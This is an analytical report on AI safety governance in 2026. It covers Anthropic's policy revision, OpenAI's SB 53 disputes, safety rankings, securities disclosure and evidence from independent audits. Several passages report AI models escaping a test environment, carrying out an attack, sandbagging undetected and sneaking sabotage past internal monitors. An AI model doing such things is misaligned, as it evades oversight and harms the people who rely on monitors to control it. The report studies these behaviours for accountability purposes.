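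Anthropic makes no promise to delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless. That is arguably the most realistic case, and it is where a developer is under the most pressure to cut corners. The company also decides for itself which situation it is in, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It now publishes a "risk report" every three to six months, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than "hard commitments". About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures.

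Outside experts must review an Anthropic risk report if it covers highly capable models and the public version has significant redactions. They see an almost complete text and may publish their disagreements, subject to confidentiality. This review is stronger than the Illinois audit in one respect, because the reviewers judge whether Anthropic's reasoning is sound and not just whether it followed its own rules. But Anthropic picks the reviewers, and people within its governance decide whether the redactions are significant enough to require a review. The reviewers also cannot block the final decision on a model, which the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally make. If their case depends heavily on other companies' models being risky anyway, the board and a trust that helps govern the company must also approve it.

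### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that a company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. For example, the research organisation RAND described its own top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

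Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose. According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that the policy change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. But Anthropic concedes in the new policy that the situation it guards against, in which one company pausing alone would leave the world less safe, "has not yet arisen".

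In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change as a repair of design flaws. Readers disagreed about whether the company had ever promised to pause even if other developers did not. One commenter quoted the line "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development" from an earlier explanation of such commitments. The commenter thought it would be odd to read this with the implied exception "unless other groups are not also delaying", but noted that the same explanation had warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone.

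Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Some decided that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and reminded people that he had called it empty. A commenter on the post asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance.

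Two other criticisms are more useful for judging voluntary promises in general. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them again. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, thinks the policy was inadequate from the start because it focused on future catastrophes instead of the harm that current chatbots cause. If she is right, even perfect compliance would have left much of the problem unaddressed.

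Anthropic changed the rule before it reached the higher levels, where compliance might have been impossible. No public evidence shows that it carried on without the required safeguards after crossing a threshold under the old policy, so it seems fairer to accuse the company of withdrawing a promise than of breaking one. That is little comfort to anyone who had relied on the promise, because a pause would matter only once it became expensive. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and version 3.4 still has the appendix on competitors.

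Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also remains voluntary. California's SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its published framework, but Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with that law. Breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy would therefore probably not violate SB 53 in itself.

### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

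*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' three charges against Anthropic: that it warns about AI systems that build better AI systems while presenting this ability to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The second charge is accurate, but the statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" poorly describes what happened in February, when the company announced the new policy and published its reasons. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that Anthropic had sought "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision.

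Damage to a company's reputation is the only penalty available for withdrawing a voluntary promise. The signatories damaged Anthropic's reputation nine months after the change, and the share sale went ahead the next day.

### How the companies compare

The most recent broad comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), covers nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathers evidence on a set of indicators, partly by surveying the companies. A panel of independent experts then grades the companies on the American scale, from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

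Anthropic scored highest in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66, a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both Cs. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

| Domain | Indicators | Highest grade | Companies graded F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
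| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |

As with the White House commitments, companies do best at publishing information. They do worst on existential safety, which concerns the risk that advanced AI escapes human control or destroys humanity.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. When METR described the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2024, all three set conditions for halting. Within two years, all three companies had weakened or dropped this commitment, the most expensive part of their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that the reviewers also flagged the industry's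 turn to military work, which several of these companies had once banned.

The index depends more on judgement than the White House study does, and a grade does not certify that a company's models are safe in use. Rankings can also change quickly. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh between the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and this one. The publisher is not neutral either, since its chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, both signed the statement against Anthropic. They signed it four months after their own index had ranked the company first, which suggests that they don't regard first place as good enough.

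Neither the index nor the White House study can assess what companies do in private. A developer that has excellent security but discloses nothing would score badly on both, and one with careless testers might do well by writing good reports.

### Promises that became law

This record can also be read more favourably. Anthropic says its policy worked as a "forcing function" inside the company, because staff had to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. To meet its own standard, the company built increasingly accurate filters for content about chemical and biological weapons and activated the full set of protections in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. California, New York and the EU then began to require such documents. GovAI agrees that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for these laws.

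The legal part of this account is well supported. California's legislature pointed to the existing frameworks in justifying SB 53, and it could hardly have required companies to publish and follow such documents if nobody had written one. The claim about Anthropic's own conduct has weaker support, because it comes from the company and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the promise. It might have built the filters anyway, since a biological attack aided by its model would be ruinous. Still, the promise set a deadline, and companies often put off work that doesn't have one.

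California and New York turned the promise to publish a framework into an enforceable duty, but they left the decision to pause to the developer. The EU's Code of Practice went further with its rule on unacceptable risks, so Anthropic, as a signatory, is still subject to a version of the promise it withdrew in February.

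## What mandatory disclosure has revealed

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model. This lets outsiders check a company's conduct against its own rules. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, has done this most persistently. In February 2026 and again in September, it accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI denies both accusations, and no official ruling on either is publicly known.

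### February: a "High" rating for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Each level requires certain safeguards. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, they include safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, and one skilled at hacking might disable the systems that OpenAI uses to monitor it.

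OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that this was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. The card also describes how OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model. OpenAI reviewed this activity only afterwards, and acknowledged that this would not be "adequate" for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment.

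The Midas Project argued that the High rating had made the misalignment safeguards mandatory and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in a note in the system card. The note said OpenAI had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed.

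The table gives OpenAI's reading some support. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards contains no such condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay from April 2025, gave the critics' reading ten months before anyone had a stake in the dispute, though it qualified that reading with "probably". The critics seem to have the better reading, but a judge could find OpenAI's reasonable.

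Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, argues that OpenAI was in breach even on its own reading. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, so he argues it should have made the same assumption about autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that it had no "robust evaluations" of long-range autonomy and reported that a US government testing centre had seen the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. That result makes autonomy harder to rule out but does not prove it, because human experts took part in the testing.

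California's attorney general has not taken a public position. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

Every important fact in the accusation came from OpenAI. The rule came from its framework, and its system card disclosed the model's rating, the weakness of the monitoring and the lack of a good test for autonomy. Mandatory disclosure should work this way, but OpenAI's candour also exposed it to legal risk. If it had rated the model below High, or omitted the remark about its monitoring, the Midas Project would have had much less basis for its accusation. Mowshowitz similarly complains that SB 53 punishes OpenAI for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them.

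The dispute also exposed a way around SB 53's rule that a company must publish and justify any material change to its framework. OpenAI did not change the text, but explained what it had meant and promised to clarify the wording in future. If that is acceptable, a company can weaken a promise without formally amending it.

### September: the missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. It also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU's Code of Practice. The document covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For every category except manipulation, a table describes three tiers of ability.

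OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI assigned no tier to any of them. The system cards used the older Preparedness Framework instead. OpenAI rated the GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026), and gave Astra the company's first Critical rating in cybersecurity (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

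The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. Its main complaint in September concerned loss of control, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't rate as a separate category. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment two months earlier. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

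Forlini says OpenAI had promised to assign each new model a tier in all four categories and to take set precautions at each tier. In the document, OpenAI promises only to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory" and attaches no particular safeguards to any tier. It also promises to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but doesn't say that these will include the tiers.

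The accusation still has some merit. OpenAI also states in the framework that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk, and SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it had to publish at least a summary. If it did not, it would have to argue that an assessment was not appropriate or practicable for its most capable model.

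The Astra card does contain plenty of relevant material. In tests where researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without detection, and it could sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. According to the framework, a Tier 2 model matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". A reader cannot tell whether "sometimes" in these tests amounts to "reliably", and the card does not give OpenAI's own judgement on that question. The cyber tier matters less because the definition of Tier 3 is almost word for word that of Critical, so anyone with both documents can work out the tier.

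After the release, OpenAI updated the Astra card on three dates in September, but none of the listed changes added a tier. In November, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53.

### Accusations against other developers

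A missing document is the easiest breach to detect because nobody has to interpret a framework to notice it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the Midas Project accused SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, of publishing no transparency report with Grok 4.5 in July 2026. The state would still have to show that the model was large enough for SB 53 to apply.

It's harder to establish which model a report covers. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published by the Midas Project, describes a February 2026 update to Google's "Deep Think" mode. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations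 applied, and later that Google had done additional tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. The Midas Project inferred that users had spent that week with an unannounced new model. The timing is consistent with that inference, but only Google has the records that would show whether it is correct.

Precise wording doesn't prevent this kind of argument either. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. According to Gallagher, the company said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49 per cent. Because the threshold was a number, xAI could dispute only which models it covered, and outsiders could see the problem within days. They could not have done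 so if xAI had promised to deploy only "honest" models.

### Does a binding text become a vaguer one?

Comparing OpenAI's two documents is a fairly direct way to test whether the risk of a fine discourages strict promises, because both describe nearly the same levels of cyber ability.

| Cyber ability | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| High, or Tier 2 | Security controls, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | "Appropriate" mitigations, and no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
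| Critical, or Tier 3 | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same as for Tier 2 |

The newer document drops the sentence that caused the February dispute, so the same dispute could hardly arise under it. It also drops the promise to halt development. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who asked after the July attack whether the model involved had met the Critical definition and whether OpenAI would put matching safeguards in place before going further. His questions rest on the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI no longer designates that document for SB 53, so even a clear breach of it might not have violated the law.

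Anthropic did something similar shortly before SB 53 took effect, when it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because it is so easy to follow.

However, the legal documents are broader in some respects. OpenAI's older framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer one sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, close to the thresholds in SB 53, and adds loss of control and manipulation as categories. The Midas Project's complaint in September that the loss-of-control tier was missing depended on that addition.

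Both companies also kept their more specific voluntary policies, which SB 53 is less likely to cover. OpenAI still rated Astra under the Preparedness Framework and reported that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not comply with its new safeguards. This pattern is what one would expect if legal risk discouraged precise promises in the documents the law requires. However, two companies are a small sample, and their lawyers may simply have wanted one document to satisfy several laws.

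### Safety disclosures to investors

Securities law also compels disclosure. Before an American company sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The statement must describe the material risks of the investment, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. For an AI developer, these can include safety risks that no AI statute requires it to disclose.

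In an amended S-1 filed on 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". By identifying the threshold and the kind of evidence it used, Anthropic told investors more than OpenAI told its readers about Astra and loss of control.

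A false statement in a registration statement exposes a company to much more legal risk than one in a safety framework. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares issued under the registration statement can sue if it contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission when it took effect. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also bring its own case, and a wilful falsehood is a crime.

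Damages depend on how much value the shares have lost, although the company can reduce them by proving that something else caused the fall. Suppose a developer sold $10 billion of shares and the price fell by 10 per cent when a false safety statement came to light. The buyers could together claim up to about $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum penalty for a single violation of California's SB 53. SB 53 also excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but section 11 does not excuse a company's false statement of fact on those grounds.

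Predictions are harder to challenge in court. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still be misleading if the company omits facts about the basis for it that a reasonable investor would expect to be told. Anthropic's statement rests on expectations, so a claimant would probably have to show that the company did not believe it or had concealed important evidence against it.

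Securities law protects investors from losing money, which limits its use for safety. Someone injured by a model cannot sue over the S-1 unless they bought shares. A company need not disclose a danger that would not matter to investors, even if it matters a great deal to others. Companies have little to lose by warning of every conceivable risk, so a long list of warnings may reveal little about what their managers expect. A developer that never offers shares to the public does not file an S-1.

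### How much companies disclosed before the law

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) appeared a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each kind of information a company disclosed. The indicators cover how a company builds its main model (including the data and computing power it uses), the model's abilities and risks, and what happens once people use it.

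The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies since the previous edition, so the fall alone does not show that the same companies had become more secretive. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and Anthropic (46) and OpenAI (35) were in the middle. The researchers suspect that the leading developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see little benefit in a high one.

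Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. SB 53 requires them to disclose almost none of this, so a developer could comply fully and still get a poor score for disclosure. The score also doesn't measure whether a company has kept its safety promises.

### When disclosure has changed conduct elsewhere

The best-known evidence that disclosure makes an industry safer comes from restaurants, and it has not held up well. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by about 20 per cent compared with the rest of California. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis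 with better data and found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grading began, so illness would have fallen anyway.

A study of mines is more encouraging and more relevant to the S-1. A 2010 US law required mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not have to report. Citations for safety violations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, while output per worker fell by about 0.9 per cent. Since the information was not new, the improvement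 must have come from putting it in front of investors and managers.

*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) found a larger effect among 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts. Federal rules had begun to require annual reports on water quality, which larger suppliers had to mail to their customers. Those larger suppliers' violations of drinking water standards fell by 30 to 44 per cent.

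The mines and water suppliers had to report violations of standards set by others, in a form that let readers compare years or companies. Inspectors had already recorded the mines' violations, so an owner could not improve its record by describing it differently. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds, and outside checks on the results are still rare. The nearest equivalent to a mine's safety record under SB 53 is the state's yearly summary of critical safety incidents, which is anonymised, so investors and customers will not be able to tell which developer had them.

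## Studies of independent audits

An independent auditor could check the tests that developers now report themselves. But an auditor's next contract usually depends on the company it examines. The best evidence of how this dependence affects audit reports comes from factories in western India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The written rules included several safeguards. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, no audit firm could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence.

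Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Together with the regulator, they took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit from a private firm, and picked half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the scheme had assigned to it at random.
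- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated some of the auditor's readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20 per cent chance of such a "back-check", but not which ones the agency would choose.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

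Near the end of the trial, the same agencies made surprise visits to a sample of the plants that had stayed in the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits, often placing it just below the limit. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, but Duflo and colleagues found that 59 per cent did. Some auditors had probably never taken the readings. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200, less than the cost of doing the work.

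The new system made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visit found that average pollution at plants under the new system had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly.

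Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly on plants in the new one, where the plant no longer chose and paid them and someone might check their work. The improvement therefore did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The trial can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus improved reporting in the second year. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

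### Which parts would work for AI

Auditors chosen by their clients face the same conflict of interest in any industry, so that part of the finding probably applies to AI. Paying auditors from a central fund would be easy to copy. Illinois already charges large frontier developers a yearly fee, and could in principle use a similar levy to pay auditors.

Assigning auditors at random is harder for frontier developers because few organisations have the skills to audit them. If only three do, and one of them works for a rival developer, choosing randomly between the other two would achieve little, although it would still prevent the developer from choosing a lenient auditor.

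Back-checks would be easier for AI in one way, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and a second team can repeat the same test on it, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. But while a pollution reading measures a physical quantity, the result of testing whether a model could help build a weapon depends partly on the testers' skill, and a skilled team may find an ability that another team misses. An auditor whose pay depended on matching a second team's results could therefore lose money for doing a better job.

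Gujarat's plants and AI developers differ most in the standard they must meet and the penalty they face. The plants had to meet numerical limits set by others, and the regulator could close them or cut off their water and electricity. An honest audit will change an AI developer's behaviour less if the developer chose its own limits and faces a fine of $1 million.

### New York's audits of hiring software

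New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. American employment officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. It allows an employer to keep using a tool with a poor result, though other laws forbid discrimination.

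In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates, as a job applicant would. Among 391 employers, they found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have been breaking the law, because Local Law 144 covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if its score is the sole factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules the human view. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside a CV and an interview can decide that its tool is exempt, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that it considers exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null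 compliance".

Nearly all the audits that the students found had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion to decide whether their tools were exempt may explain the good results. An employer with a lower ratio had an incentive to decide that its tool was exempt, since a published ratio of 0.6, for example, could help a rejected candidate sue.

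New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and it had received two in two years. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, the helpline misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

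An Illinois developer will find it harder to avoid audits unnoticed. Its duty to have an audit depends on its revenue and the computing power used for its models. It can dispute those figures, but it can't escape the duty by describing its product differently. It must also publish a version of each audit, so anyone will be able to see if one is missing.

### Audits of online platforms in Europe

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires a yearly independent audit of every platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Large accounting and consulting firms wrote most of the first reports, which appeared in late 2024.

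The company chooses and pays the auditor, as in Illinois. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result, bars an audit firm from selling the company related services for a year before and after the audit, and requires the company to change audit firms after ten years. Plants in Gujarat had to change auditors after three years, but this requirement did not stop false reports.

European auditors give an opinion on whether a platform met its statutory duties, including the duty to assess and reduce risks to society. But the Act doesn't specify how much reduction is enough, and the platform has to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, so in practice the platform may still have a lot of influence over the standard.

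The company must respond to an unfavourable audit opinion within a month, and justify any decision to reject a recommendation. It may remove confidential information from the published report, but the Commission gets the full text. In Illinois, even the attorney general is entitled only to a redacted copy.

It is hard to establish whether these audits have made platforms safer. The duty applies to every service of that size, so, unlike in Gujarat, there is no comparison group of similar platforms without audits.

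### A plan for auditing frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed plan for auditing AI developers. Its lead author also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims. The paper defines an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep and secure access to information that isn't public.

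Under the plan, the auditor should examine the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. An auditor who finds that a developer's best-known chatbot is safe may have missed a more capable model that only the developer's staff use. The finding may also go out of date when the developer loosens a filter or gives the chatbot a new tool. Strong protection for the public product does little good if the model's weights are stored on a poorly defended server. The plan covers misuse, unintended behaviour and weak information security. It also covers social harms such as addiction and self-harm, which the California and New York laws leave out.

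Because audits vary so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to show how much readers should trust each audit's results.

In an **AAL-1 (limited assurance)** audit, the auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, switch safety filters on and off, and read a small amount of internal material, but takes most of what the company says on trust. The auditor could report, for example, finding no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks, but could miss an ability that takes great skill to draw out and would not learn of an undisclosed model.

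An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months at least. The auditor sees some of the model's internal workings, samples of the training and testing logs, and records of how the company allocates its computing power. It interviews staff, repeats some of the company's own tests, and checks that the model it examined is the one the company has deployed. This should expose carelessness, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice, but the auditor still assumes the company isn't deliberately deceiving it.

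At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, a lead auditor stays for several years, with full access to every model and authority to investigate anything. It monitors the company continuously and can follow major decisions as managers make them. A separate oversight body receives the unredacted reports. Such an audit should detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, unless the company has tampered with the monitoring.

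AAL-4, very high assurance, is for readers who think the company may well be cheating. Several independently selected teams make surprise inspections, test hardware for tampering and rely on logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Whistleblowers can earn a reward. This level is modeled on the verification of arms control treaties, and its designers think the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

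The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026, but says both might be ready during 2027 if serious investment begins quickly.

Their cost estimates are very rough: $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. These sums are small for a large frontier developer, and developers worry more about leaks. They have some reason to, because auditors who know their secrets become targets too. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed METR's systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The plan suggests that auditors work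 on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. It also calls for test environments that the developer can't observe, so that the developer can't train a model to pass.

To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial relationships under the plan and work on standard terms, so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor. Staff would also have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer, in either direction. The plan also proposes an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors", similar to the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The requirement that someone other than the developer pay the auditor applies only at AAL-3.

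The evidence from Gujarat suggests that this is too late. The old system there also had licensing, limits on long relationships between auditors and clients, and a threat of disqualification, yet a large share of the reports were false. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the two levels that the plan recommends for now, the developer could still choose and pay its auditor. The plan calls for urgent work on other ways to pay but doesn't require any of them at these levels. Many of the plan's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including three at METR, so they know the practical difficulties well but also have an interest in the outcome.

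### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety documents several times since 2025. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of a February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. Other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it that the risk was low.

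METR published its largest review so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November 2026. The review examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps to build a better one, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than safeguards or laws can adapt.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as calling this access "unprecedented".

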